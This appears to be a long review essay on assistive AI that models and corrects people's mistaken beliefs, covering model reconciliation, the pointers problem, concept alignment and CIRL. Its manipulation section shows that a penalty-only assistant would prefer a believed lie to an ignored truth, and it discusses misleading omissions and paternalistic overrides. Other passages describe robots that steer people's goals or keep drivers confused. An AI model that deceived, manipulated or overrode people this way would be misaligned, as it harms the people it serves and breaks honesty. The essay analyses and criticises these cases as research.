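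The researchers tested the algorithm by removing facts at random from the model the human was supposed to have. In one set of planning problems with ten differences between the models, the explanation needed only one or two corrections. In another set with five differences, it needed four or five. Searching for the smallest explanation can be slow. With three differences, it took between 2 and 18 seconds in one type of problem, but with ten differences it took between 48 seconds and almost two hours.

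*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation - An Empirical Study* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) then tried the idea with people in a mock search-and-rescue mission. First, 22 people explained routes to a teammate whose map was out of date. Those with no length limit mostly listed every difference between the maps, while those who had to be brief mostly gave the smallest sufficient explanation, as the algorithm does. People were more convinced that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added notes.

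Another 27 people then judged a robot's routes in a game. They won 50 points for a correct judgement, lost 20 for an incorrect one and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Most of those who asked for explanations judged the routes correctly. But when the route was already the best one on their own map, players still asked for an explanation about a third of the time. Apparently they couldn't always tell that it was the best, although the method assumes that they can work out the best plan.

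The game also shows how much worse a plan can be when it follows someone's mistaken model. The robot's own best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and took an average of 2.5 corrections to explain. Routes that matched the player's expectations needed no explanation but had an average cost of 16. Compromise routes took one correction and had an average cost of 8.5. These averages come partly from different maps, so the true increase in cost from conforming may be larger or smaller.

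*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) acknowledges that the method assumes a perfectly rational person, but says studies have found its explanations useful in many situations. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that the original method also assumes the robot knows the person's model. An assistant that has to estimate this model may explain away a mistake the person never made and miss one they did make.

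### Choosing for the walker

The cart has to go one way or the other. With the same penalties as before, going inland wastes 4 if the walker's fear is mistaken, and taking the cliff path costs her an extra 6 if she really dislikes edges. Let q be the probability that her fear is mistaken. Taking the cliff path is better on average when

4q > 6(1 − q), or q > 0.6.

The assistant's estimate of 0.75 therefore favours the cliff path. But the assistant could first ask her or tell her about the rock. The table shows how much each response gains on average compared with going inland, not counting the nuisance of being interrupted.

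| Response | q = 0.6 | q = 0.75 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take her along the cliff | 0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Ask, and get a reliable answer | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Tell her the rock is dry, and she believes it | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Tell her, with a 50% chance that she ignores it | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

A question that settles the matter is worth most at q = 0.6, where the assistant has no reason to prefer either path. If the interruption would bother her by less than 2.4, the assistant should ask. That threshold falls to 1.5 at q = 0.75 and 0.6 at q = 0.9, because the assistant would probably have chosen correctly anyway.

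Real answers are less reliable. Suppose she gives the true reason 80% of the time, whichever reason it is. At q = 0.6, the question is then worth 1.44. At q = 0.9 it is worth nothing, because her answer can't change what the assistant does. Even if she says she dislikes edges, the probability that she is afraid only falls to 0.69, and the assistant would still take the cliff path.

Telling her the truth could also remove her fear before she sets out, an advantage the table leaves out. If the assistant drives a frightened walker along the cliff without explaining, she will be frightened the whole way. If this distress has a penalty of 2, the threshold for taking the cliff path rises from 0.6 to 0.75, and if the penalty is 4 or more, the unexplained trip is never worth taking. A single message might save her 4 on every later trip.

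### When the assistant is wrong

So far, the assistant has known for certain that the rock is dry. Suppose there is a probability e that it is mistaken and that the true chance of a fall is 0.10, as the walker fears. This adds 10e to the expected penalty of the cliff path, whatever her reason for avoiding it. The cliff path is then better only when

q > 0.6 + e.

Each percentage point of doubt about the rock therefore raises the threshold by one percentage point. At q = 0.75, the assistant should stay inland if there is more than a 15% chance that it is wrong about the rock. Her reluctance should increase the assistant's doubt, since she may have noticed ice that its camera missed. Asking what she has seen could correct both the assistant's own model and its estimate of hers.

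Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built this kind of two-way correction into a wheelchair-mounted robot arm. The user starts by asking why the robot can't do something, such as pick up "the greenish cup". A language model compares the question with the robot's records to find where the user's expectations differ from them. The robot may not recognise that type of object, may not have detected this one, may have no record of how to perform the action, or may require something else to happen first. The robot doesn't need a complete model of the user, because the question shows what the user expects.

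The robot then explains its view, and the user can disagree. If the robot says it can't use the microwave because the door is closed, the user can reply that the door is open, and the robot changes its record. If the robot hasn't seen an object, it can suggest moving the wheelchair to see better.

The researchers tested explanations and suggested remedies on 40 simulated episodes, running each one three times. The system was correct every time about objects missing from its records. It was correct 79% of the time when it explained what had to happen before an action, and 78% when it suggested how to find an object. Many of the errors in the explanations came from obscure names in the robot's records. The records called one kitchen cabinet "ikea_bagganas", after the product, and the language model sometimes took it for an IKEA bag. Adding a dictionary of such terms raised the accuracy of the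 explanations from 79% to 92%.

Besch and colleagues have not yet run a user study, so they don't know whether people would find the explanations helpful or notice the robot's mistakes. The robot accepts what the user says about things like the microwave door without checking. This works when the robot is wrong, but if the user is wrong, it replaces a true belief with a false one. If the walker told such a robot that the rock was wet, it would plan around her mistake. A safer design would keep both the old belief and the user's claim until someone had looked again.

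### When helping becomes manipulation

Suppose the assistant falsely tells the walker that a landslide has made the inland path much harder. She will then choose the cliff path even if she dislikes edges, which would leave her worse off by 6. Telling her truthfully that the rock is dry changes her mind only if she is afraid of falling. If she would believe either message, the truth is therefore better than the lie whenever there is any chance that she really dislikes edges.

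The calculation can change if she is likely to doubt the truth. At q = 0.9, a lie that she believes gains 3.0 on average, while a true message that she has a 50% chance of ignoring gains 1.8. An assistant that counts only the penalties of the two paths would choose the lie, so designers who want an honest assistant have to forbid lying separately.

Chakraborti and colleagues include such a restriction by requiring every correction to agree with the robot's own model. They warn that without it, a robot could offer explanations it knows are false. They accept that such explanations raise serious ethical concerns, but also describe white lies as an exciting subject for research.

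An explanation can also mislead by leaving things out. Chakraborti's robot gives only the facts that make its plan look best. This is harmless if the plan would still look best to a person who knew everything. But suppose the cliff path is dry and full of nesting gulls, and the assistant doesn't mention the gulls because it assumes she won't mind them. If she does mind, she has lost the chance to object. The assistant can check whether its help would still work if she knew exactly what it was doing. An exaggerated tilt indicator could pass this check, unlike the false landslide.

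Overriding someone for their own good is paternalism, even if the assistant never says anything false. It is easiest to justify when the danger is serious and there is no time to talk. If the rock were icy and the true chance of a fall were 0.50, the cliff path would have an expected penalty of 54. An assistant that saw the walker heading there, unaware of the danger, would have good reason to stop the cart first and explain afterwards.

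On dry rock, the assistant has time to explain first. If she believes that she can't slip and still asks to go inland, she almost certainly dislikes edges, and taking her along the cliff would make her worse off by about 5.5 on average. If she may have ignored the message, the earlier odds of 3 to 2 in favour of fear still apply. They give a probability of 0.6, which is exactly the threshold, where asking her a question is most valuable.

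## What if the person divides the world into different concepts?

The walker and her assistant disagree about whether the rock is slippery, but both of their models include rock, wetness and falls. Every method so far makes a similar assumption, that the person and the assistant share a list of possible states and differ only over how likely those states are or what leads to what. This assumption may fail when a landowner asks an assistant to keep her woods healthy, because the assistant's model might record leaf colour and bird counts for every hectare but have no entry for health.

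### The pointers problem

*The Pointers Problem* (2020), a post by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, sets out the difficulty. The argument goes roughly as follows.

1. People care about things they can't observe directly. A woman wants her friend to be happy, but she can only see his smile, which may be a grimace.
2. She infers his happiness from what she sees. Happiness is therefore a latent variable in her internal model, meaning something the model includes to explain her observations. Trees and other people are latent variables too.
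3. She wants him to be happy, and a trick that convinced her he was happy wouldn't give her what she wants.
4. A more detailed description of the world doesn't help by itself. People valued their friends before anyone had heard of quantum fields, and she has no preferences about his molecules.
5. Her variables may match nothing in the assistant's model, or several things. Someone might want ghosts to be happy, for example.
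6. If the assistant uses her model, it inherits her mistakes. If it uses its own, it may have nothing to put into her reward.

The pointers problem is to find which variables in the world, or in the assistant's model, correspond to the ones the person cares about, and to define "correspond."

Her behaviour can't settle this, because she acts on her estimate of the latent variable. Suppose she values her friend's happiness at 10, and thinks he is happy 90% of the time when he smiles and 20% of the time when he doesn't. A smile is then worth 9 to her and its absence is worth 2. In general, if x is the latent variable, o is what she observes and a is what she does, her choices are the same as those of someone with the reward

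R′(o,a) = Σ P(x|o,a) · R(x),

who cares only about observations and actions. An assistant could predict her perfectly with R′ and still learn the wrong goal. The mistake would show when the assistant found a way to produce smiles that she had never thought of.

### Two meanings of "healthy"

Suppose the landowner has judged four woods from the path that runs past them.

| Wood | Canopy in leaf | Bird species | View from the path | Her verdict from the path |
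|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Wood | 90% | 32 | Green | Healthy |
| Mill Wood | 80% | 27 | Green | Healthy |
| Far Wood | 35% | 9 | Brown | Unhealthy |
| Long Wood | 40% | 11 | Green | Healthy |

Whether a wood looks green from the path predicts all four of her verdicts. An assistant that chose the translation that best predicted her verdicts would conclude that "healthy" means "green from the path", and might plant a screen of evergreens in front of a dying wood. Later she walks into Long Wood, sees the bare trees behind the green edge, and says she was wrong. Her correction is good evidence that she was talking about the wood itself and not how it looked from the path.

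Two other translations fit her corrected verdicts equally well. "Healthy" could mean that at least 60% of the canopy is in leaf, or that at least 20 species of bird live in the wood. If the assistant starts out considering these equally likely, her verdicts on the four woods give it no reason to favor either.

Far Wood needs replanting. A dense spruce plantation would have 95% of its canopy in leaf and 6 species of bird, so it would be healthy under the canopy translation and unhealthy under the bird translation. Suppose the spruce is worth 10 to her if she means the canopy and −10 if she means the birds, while a mixture of native trees is worth 6 either way. If the two meanings are equally likely, the spruce is worth 0 on average, which is less than the mixture. The assistant should plant spruce only if the probability that she means the canopy exceeds 0.8.

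The assistant could also ask her. But she may never have had to separate leaves from birds. If so, she will be deciding what to mean by "healthy" from now on, and the assistant shouldn't treat her answer as a report of what she meant all along.

### Carrying a goal into a new model

The same difficulty arises for a single agent that replaces its own model of the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, where temperature is defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that makes no reference to atoms, its goal no longer determines which states are good.

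De Blanc proposes building a map φ from states of the new model to states of the old one, then scoring each new state by the value of the old states it maps to. A second map goes the other way. A program adjusts both maps so that each model can predict the other's transitions and sensory signals as accurately as possible.

The test case is an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. It then learns that there are five places. The table shows the best map from ten runs of the program. The last column shows the same map applied to a different goal, standing second from the left.

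| Place in the new model | Matching place in the old model | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is second from the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The right-hand end carries over cleanly because the agent can recognise it in both models. With the other goal, the arithmetic produces a compromise that gives the middle place half the value, but nothing in either model shows that the agent would think it half as good.

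De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large models. An assistant would also have to estimate the old model, because it is in someone else's head.

### When a translation must exist

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent's concept is guaranteed to be a function of another's. They assume that both agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world, such as the northern and southern halves of a wood, and that each agent's latent variables fully explain the connection between the two parts. This means that once you know those variables, observing one part doesn't help you predict the other any better.

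Under these assumptions, the landowner's concept is guaranteed to be a function of the assistant's latent variables if and only if each half of the wood is enough on its own to determine it. This condition is necessary because the assistant could use a complete description of the northern half as its latent variable, which would trivially explain the connection between the halves. Her concept must then be determined by the northern half alone and, by the same argument, by the southern half alone. Temperature is an example, because any sizeable part of a gas at equilibrium is enough to determine the temperature of the whole.

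The result also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The majority side is nearly always the same in both batches, so knowing it for the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. By the theorem, anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side.

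This is encouraging, since the agents can disagree about everything else. But it doesn't show which of the two meanings the landowner intends. If either half of a wood reveals both its leaf cover and its range of birds, the assistant can translate both concepts perfectly and still not know which one she calls health. Wentworth and Lorell accept that agents still have to work out which words refer to which variables.

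It is also unclear how many of the concepts people care about meet the condition. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes work on natural latents for repeatedly using gases, dogs and trees as examples and rarely trying "friendship" or "goodness". In the comments, one reader proposes "honesty" as a test. An ant trap deceives ants, but few people would call the person who set it dishonest, perhaps because people don't think of themselves as communicating with ants. The commenter worries that a much more capable AI might see its dealings with people the same way.

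### Letting the person judge the translation

Abram Demski's follow-up post, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), argues that looking for the most faithful translation is almost the right approach. If there is no good translation, an assistant should fail gracefully instead of acting on the best one available.

Demski uses depression as an example. People talk about it as one hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce each other. An assistant with this more detailed model might have no variable for depression. Demski suggests that it should estimate depression in a way that people believe tracks the truth. People can believe this of someone whose model they don't share. For example, they might trust a distinguished psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed a person is over their own. The assistant's estimates have to match what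 people take to be the true condition, because if they only had to match people's own estimates, the assistant could succeed by fooling everyone.

This makes the person's standards part of what the assistant has to learn, and sometimes those standards don't give an answer. Suppose someone explains honesty, diligence and family loyalty as ways of keeping the ghosts of their ancestors happy. If they learn that there are no ghosts, they might keep the values and drop the explanation, drop everything they had justified by ghosts, or try to work out which values they would have held anyway. Honesty looked like an instrumental goal, which should disappear with the false belief, but this person may not trust their first reaction and may want help thinking it through. An assistant that only predicted the reaction and acted on it would overlook this.

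A reviewer of Wentworth's post gives a more formal reply. Because people learn, their model is better understood as a starting point that allows for many possible worlds, each more detailed than the model. Each world comes with a map from its states to the person's rough categories, and a state's reward is the reward of the category it maps to. The assistant would adopt the person's starting beliefs as well as their goals, and would do better than the person because it has better sensors and more computing power. The rough categories never change in this scheme, so it fits the example of the landowner better than that of the believer in ghosts.

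### Details people leave out

A concept can also be missing from someone's plan because they don't need it. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that people choose a simplified version of a problem, c, by weighing how well it works against how complicated it is:

value of c = U(π_c) − |c|.

Here π_c is the best plan for the simplified problem, U is how well that plan does in the real one, and |c| is the number of details included. If ignoring an obstacle would add three steps to a journey, including it raises U by 3 and |c| by 1, a net gain of 2. If ignoring it would change nothing, the person is better off leaving it out.

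In the first experiment, 161 people moved a dot through 12 mazes, each with seven obstacles in plain view. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The model's predictions of which obstacles people would include matched these ratings well (an effect size of 0.52 when the researchers split the 84 obstacles into high and low). In another experiment, 78 people had to say which of two obstacles had been in the maze they had just finished. These mazes included obstacles that were far from the best route but mattered for choosing it, and the model again predicted what people remembered.

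Memory is indirect evidence, since people might remember whatever they looked at or walked past. Ho and colleagues therefore had 88 people look at the same patterns without planning, and 80 others follow a trail of breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's route. The model still helped explain the planners' memories after accounting for both groups. It also predicted which obstacles people uncovered when they had to hover a mouse over each one to see it.

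These people had no false belief about the obstacles they ignored. An assistant that treated every omission as a mistake would keep telling them about walls they were never going to hit. It should first check whether knowing the missing detail would improve the person's plan.

Ho and colleagues left open how people find a good simplification without first solving the full problem. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, suggest that people build it as they go. They imagine what will happen, look where the imagined events lead, and add an object only when they find one that matters. If so, what a person leaves out may depend on how far they have planned, and if an assistant waits a moment, the person may notice a left-out obstacle themselves.

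Some omissions from a person's model of the world do harm. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) imagine that Alice wants coffee from a bakery in a closed courtyard. She doesn't realise she could cut through an unlocked building, so she goes to a fast-food place instead. Their algorithm jointly infers her reward and her simplified model of the dynamics, meaning how her actions change her situation. When they tested the idea in three maze grids, a simulated person reached their preferred goal in only one. The joint algorithm still identified the preference, while an algorithm that inferred only rewards inferred the wrong preference with high confidence.

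Of 100 people who watched the same routes, 70% got this case right, and at least 98% got each of three easier cases right. People's answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint algorithm and 0.757 with the other, but each correlation is based on only four cases. Participants also read in the instructions that some people might not notice the shortcuts.

*Concept Alignment* (2024) argues that people and AI systems must align their concepts before their values. The 2023 algorithm does both at once, which seems more realistic, since what Alice wants is part of the evidence for what she has noticed. But it can only use simplifications of its own map, so it could infer that Alice ignores unlocked buildings, but not that the landowner has a concept it lacks.

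### Teaching a concept directly

The alternative is for the person to teach the assistant the concept before it tries to learn their goals. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, review more than 100 papers on how robots represent tasks, and define how well a robot's representation φ_R matches a person's φ_H:

alignment = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ·dim(φ_R).

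F is the best simple (linear) conversion from the robot's features to the person's. The sum is the total error that remains after this conversion, over all the situations the two might observe. The last term penalises each feature the robot uses, with λ setting the size of the penalty, because irrelevant features can lead the robot to learn accidental patterns.

That penalty could cause trouble in the woods. A robot can fit the formula only to cases it has seen, and in those cases leaf cover and bird counts lead to the same judgments. The robot may be able to drop one of them with little loss of accuracy, but it can't tell which one it will need when someone suggests spruce.

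A person can teach a robot a feature with a feature trace, leading it from a situation where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. Because the feature weakens steadily along the way, a trace of 20 points gives 190 pairwise comparisons. The landowner could walk the assistant from her healthiest wood to her sickest. If they passed through a spruce plantation, its place in the order would help to distinguish the two meanings.

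Bobu and colleagues describe a study in which features that people taught one at a time had about a third of the alignment error of raw observations. The advantage disappeared when the learned features were noisy. Few studies have measured alignment directly, and teaching takes effort, so this approach is better suited to a few important concepts than to everything a person might care about.

A language model needs less teaching, because it has read a great deal about how people use words like "healthy". But correct answers to ordinary questions don't show that it has the same concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) points out that an exam designed for people is a valid test of a model only if the model misunderstands things in the ways people do. A person who calls Oak Wood healthy and Far Wood unhealthy will probably also have a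 sensible opinion about the spruce, but a model might give the same two answers and then say something about the spruce that no person would. A better test would consist mostly of cases like the spruce, where the plausible translations disagree.

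## What changes when the person learns and forms a view of the assistant?

Suppose the walker thinks she has a 0.10 chance of falling on the cliff path, but a friend persuades her to try it and she doesn't fall. If she moves her estimate 30% of the way towards each outcome she sees, counting a safe trip as 0 and a fall as 1, it drops to 0.07. Two more safe trips bring it below 0.04, the point at which the two paths look equally good to her.

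| Safe trips along the cliff so far | Her estimate of the chance of falling | Probability that she takes the cliff path next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.25% |
| 1 | 0.07 | 4.7% |
| 2 | 0.049 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.034 | 64% |

An assistant that still puts her estimate at 0.10 will expect her to go inland. When she doesn't, it will probably conclude that she has started to like cliffs.

Without her friend, she would have learned about the cliff very slowly. She learns nothing about it from inland trips, and with a 0.25% chance of choosing the cliff path on each trip, she would make about 400 trips on average before trying it once.

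### A rule for how beliefs change

In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka, Dragan and Bajcsy treat a person's internal model as something that changes by a rule:

mₜ₊₁ = f(m₀, x₀…xₜ₊₁, h₀…hₜ).

Here m is the person's internal model, such as their belief about how strongly a robot responds to a command. The x's are the states they have seen, and the h's are the commands they have given. The walker's 30% rule is a simple example of f.

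The researchers inferred the rule from recordings of people learning to control a robot. Their algorithm searches for the rule and starting belief that make the recorded commands most probable, assuming that people act nearly optimally on what they believe at each moment. The full calculation is too slow because every change of belief requires a new plan, so they approximated the physics with linear equations and the reward with a quadratic function. This gives a formula for the best command under any belief. They represented the rule, f, with a transformer, a type of neural network that can imitate many ways of learning.

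A robot that knows the rule can plan to change what the person believes. In the teaching experiments, the robot's reward was

−‖m − m\*‖² − ‖u − h‖²,

where m\* is the truth and u is the command the robot carries out. The first part penalises the person's error, and the second penalises the robot for departing from their command.

Tian and colleagues first tried this on simulated people controlling a lunar lander or a robot arm with a faulty motor. Some adjusted their beliefs after every observation, and others ignored small surprises. The robot corrected their beliefs faster than practice alone did, and in three of the four combinations of task and learner it then stopped interfering. It never stopped interfering with the arm users who ignored small surprises, because their remaining error was too small for them to notice. The walker might be hard to teach for the same reason, since someone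 who expects to fall one time in ten won't be very surprised by a safe trip.

The researchers then recorded 12 people learning to steer a real arm by hand gestures, and tested the teaching robot on 10 others. The arm drifted to one side, and the robot exaggerated the drift at first so that people would notice it. People's commands were closer to optimal with teaching than without it (F(1,19) = 12.943, p = 0.001), but they didn't feel that they had improved or that they understood the arm any better.

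The study used people's commands as a stand-in for their beliefs, and measured them while the robot was still teaching. Another round without teaching would show whether people had learned how the arm moves or were only reacting to the exaggerated drift. The researchers also fitted one average rule to everybody. They warn that if people have another bias, such as planning only a short way ahead, the rule will also reflect that bias, and the robot may influence them in unintended ways.

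*AToM* (2025), which predicts how people's movements change over repeated encounters with a robot, objects to assuming that there is a true value for a person's model to approach. This objection is weak for a drifting arm, because anyone can measure the drift. It matters more for people's goals, which Tian and colleagues also let the robot change in simulation. In one case, the person wants to put an object in a tray without noticing that the tray is too full. That goal is instrumental and rests on a false belief, so changing it seems helpful. But the algorithm does not distinguish instrumental goals from final ones, so it would work just as well on a final goal.

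### People adapt to the machine

People also learn how the machine behaves. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) tested a simulated self-driving car that tried to slow other drivers down, for example by merging in front of them. The car's model assumed that people would always respond in the same way. Drivers gave way at first, but over 36 encounters the 45 online participants learned to pass the car more often, and the 10 people in a driving simulator got further along the road. The simulator drivers had practised to an expert level beforehand, so better driving skill probably doesn't explain their result.

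The researchers' alternative estimates both a person's current strategy and how it changes. In a study with 20 drivers, a car using this model continued to slow people down over 30 encounters in each of two settings. In another study, 11 people repeatedly crossed the path of a drone. A simplified version of the method made the drone switch unpredictably between pushing ahead and giving way, so that people couldn't work out its goal. This drone spent less time backing away from people than one with a fixed model of them.

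Neither machine was an assistant, and the car's reward was higher when the driver made less progress. A model of how people learn can therefore help a machine teach them or keep them confused, depending on the reward its designers choose.

### What people think the assistant is trying to do

Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, describe a person and an AI agent who need both a hydrant and an extinguisher to put out a fire. The hydrant is closer to both of them, and they can't talk. If the AI expects the person to take the hydrant whatever the AI does, it has to go to the farther extinguisher. If it expects the person to watch where it is going and respond, it can head for the hydrant and leave the extinguisher to the person.

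Their model of what the person believes extends level-k reasoning, an idea from economics about how far players think about each other. A level-0 player ignores the other players' reasoning. A level-1 player assumes that the others are level-0, a level-2 player assumes that they are level-1, and so on. Yu and colleagues stop at level 1, but their level-0 player moves as real people do instead of perfectly. They trained a neural network on recorded games to imitate those moves. A person who watches the AI then updates their belief about its goal g by

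B(g | moves) ∝ λ(g) · Π π(a|s,g),

where λ(g) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand and π(a|s,g) is the chance that a level-0 player with that goal would make each move.

Suppose the AI makes two moves towards a star, and the only other possible goal is a triangle. If a perfect player would make each move with probability 0.95 when going for the star and 0.05 when going for the triangle, the odds on the star rise to 361 to 1. If an ordinary player's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3, the odds are only 4 to 1. An AI that expects people to use the perfect player's probabilities will treat its goal as obvious when they are still unsure.

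In the main game, a person and an AI moved around an 8-by-8 grid. Each could reach one star and one triangle, and they scored only if they finished on the same shape without colliding. The researchers recruited 890 people for the three main experiments and 1,100 for versions on a smaller grid. The table covers the main experiments and one of the smaller-grid versions.

| What the experiment tested | People | Result |
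|---|---|---|
| Predicting people's moves when their goal is known | 190 | 79% correct with the learned model; 45% if people are assumed to take the shortest path |
| Predicting which of two goals people attribute to another player | 200 | 57.6% correct with a realistic level-0 player; 49.8% with a perfect one |
| Making the AI's goal easier to read | 300 | People read it best when the AI planned with the realistic belief model |
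| Playing together | 400 | Highest joint score with the AI that allowed for people's beliefs |

A coin toss would predict people's beliefs correctly half the time, which makes the gain in predicting them less impressive. People identified the AI's true goal 59.4% of the time, so always predicting that they had guessed correctly would have been slightly more accurate than the belief model. Because people's guesses were so noisy, the researchers turned to rewarding the AI for moves that revealed its goal.

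The evidence about joint performance is stronger. The researchers first used 10,000 simulated layouts to compare an AI that modelled only how people move with one that also modelled what people believe about the AI's goal.

| Simulated partner | Score with the AI that models behaviour only | Score with the AI that also models beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI's intentions | 0.633 | 0.576 |
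| Infers the AI's intentions | 0.657 | 0.768 |

Modelling beliefs therefore helps only if the partner is paying attention. The 400 real people apparently were, because they scored significantly more with the second AI than with the first (p < 0.0001). The second AI also did better than an AI trained with copies of itself and two trained with a variety of partners. In one layout, it moved upwards to show that it was going for the star, and 10 of 12 people went for the star too. The AI trained with copies of itself moved down without making its goal clear, and only 5 of 13 people matched it.

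Adding the belief model also raised the accuracy of predicting people's moves in these games from 61% to 73%. The 61% comes from a model that picked the person's goal at random, so part of the gain may come from having any reasonable guess at the goal. Yu and colleagues also assume that people keep interpreting the AI in the same way, but the drivers who learned to pass Sagheb's car give some reason to doubt this.

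### What people think the assistant knows or can do

A person's movements can show what they expect a robot to do. For example, someone who thinks a robot arm might swing out may leave more room than someone who thinks it will stay over the box it is packing. Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, used inverse planning to infer such expectations. Their formula averages the value of each step over the moves the person expects the robot to make. They told 102 people whether a virtual robot would stay still, move at random, head for their starting point or chase them, then had them steer a character past it. People's steps gave some information about which behavior they expected, but the inference was noisy.

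People who teach a machine also have to judge what it has learned. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) studied this with a card-sorting game in *What Do You Think I Think?* The teacher knows a rule, such as red cards in the first bin and blue in the second, and sorts cards until the learner has worked it out. Teachers tend to keep showing red and blue cards because these resemble the rule, and to forget the cards that would eliminate other rules, such as one based on shape.

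The learner in the study estimated what the teacher thought it knew. When this estimate differed from what it knew, the learner told the teacher how it had interpreted the lesson and which other rule was still possible. The 30 people in the analysis chose more informative cards when teaching this learner than when teaching two others that could make as many statements but didn't estimate the teacher's view of their knowledge. They also rated its feedback as more useful, at 3.62 compared with 3.14 for each of the others. But they were no more confident that they understood what this learner knew, and many couldn't tell the learners apart.

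A person can also believe that a machine is learning when it isn't. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. In three of them, the robot wasn't learning, but its scripted movements and gaze made it look responsive. People exaggerated their demonstrations and adjusted their timing to help it, but this had no effect on what it did later. An assistant that treated those exaggerated demonstrations as the person's normal behaviour would misjudge what they wanted.

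### When help hides the mistake

Now suppose the path is icy and the true chance of slipping is 0.50, but the walker thinks the path is safe. Her cart has a stabiliser that catches every slip so smoothly that she doesn't notice. After ten trips, her false belief is stronger, because every trip has gone as she expected. She may be badly hurt the first time she goes out on foot.

The assistant's evidence is no better. It can't tell from those ten trips which of the two walkers it is helping, because a walker who knew about the ice but trusted the stabiliser would also have made them. To interpret the trips, the assistant has to account for its own help and work out what she would do under each combination of beliefs about the ice and the cart.

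Some assistance, by design, removes a person's reason to correct a mistaken model. Reddy's assistant translated key presses into the outcomes people expected, so the simulated user who ignored inertia saw a point that moved as if it had none. That user has no reason to learn about inertia and will control the point just as badly when the assistance is off. The Lunar Lander players who felt that they understood the physics better with assistance felt this partly because the assistant was translating their key presses.

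The assistant could ask the walker which way she would go if the stabiliser were off. If she knows about the ice, she will say inland, and if she thinks the path is safe, she will say the cliff. The assistant could also tell her each time the stabiliser catches a slip, so that she can learn from the slip without falling.

Where mistakes do little harm, the assistant can let people make them. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) found that several people revised their first assumptions about an AI partner's ability as they watched it work. It suggests giving people low-risk chances to try different divisions of labour before they rely on one. For example, a wheelchair user could practise with the joystick in an empty room with the steering help off, and both the user and the assistant would learn from it. On the icy path, the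 assistant should keep the stabiliser on and explain why.

### Teaching as a game for two

The person and the assistant each draw conclusions from what the other does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, both players' actions, and θ, the numbers that describe what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. Both players see the state and each other's actions, and because they share the reward, the human has a reason to teach the robot about θ and the robot has a reason to learn it.

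In one example, a human makes paperclips or staples while a robot watches, and then the robot makes many more. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human likes staples very slightly more. If the human ignored the robot, they would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that they much prefer staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If the human instead made one of each, they would get only 1.00 at first, but the robot would then make 50 of each, worth 50. The human would lose 0.02 on their own choice and gain 4.1 from the robot's work.

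If the person makes one of each item and the robot then makes 50 of each, the total is worth 51. If the person makes two staples and the robot makes 90 more, the total is worth 92(1 − θ). Making one of each is therefore better than making two staples when θ is above 41/92 (about 0.45) and, by symmetry, better than making two of the other item when θ is below 51/92 (about 0.55). A robot that assumes people just do what is best at the moment will therefore be wrong about people who are trying to teach it.

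Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 different rewards, and the robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after ones that collected the most reward. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made such games much faster to solve and dropped the requirement that the human be rational. The best pair of strategies still depends on the players having agreed how to interpret each other, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept in their 2016 paper that this is unrealistic.

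The basic game also has a single set of dynamics, T(s′|s, a_H, a_R), which both players know, so the walker can't be wrong about the rock. Telling her that it is dry has no value because the game assumes she already knows, and the robot has to treat her trip inland as information about θ. A robot that expects her to teach it could make a worse error, since it may interpret an especially wide detour as a deliberate lesson about how much she hates edges.

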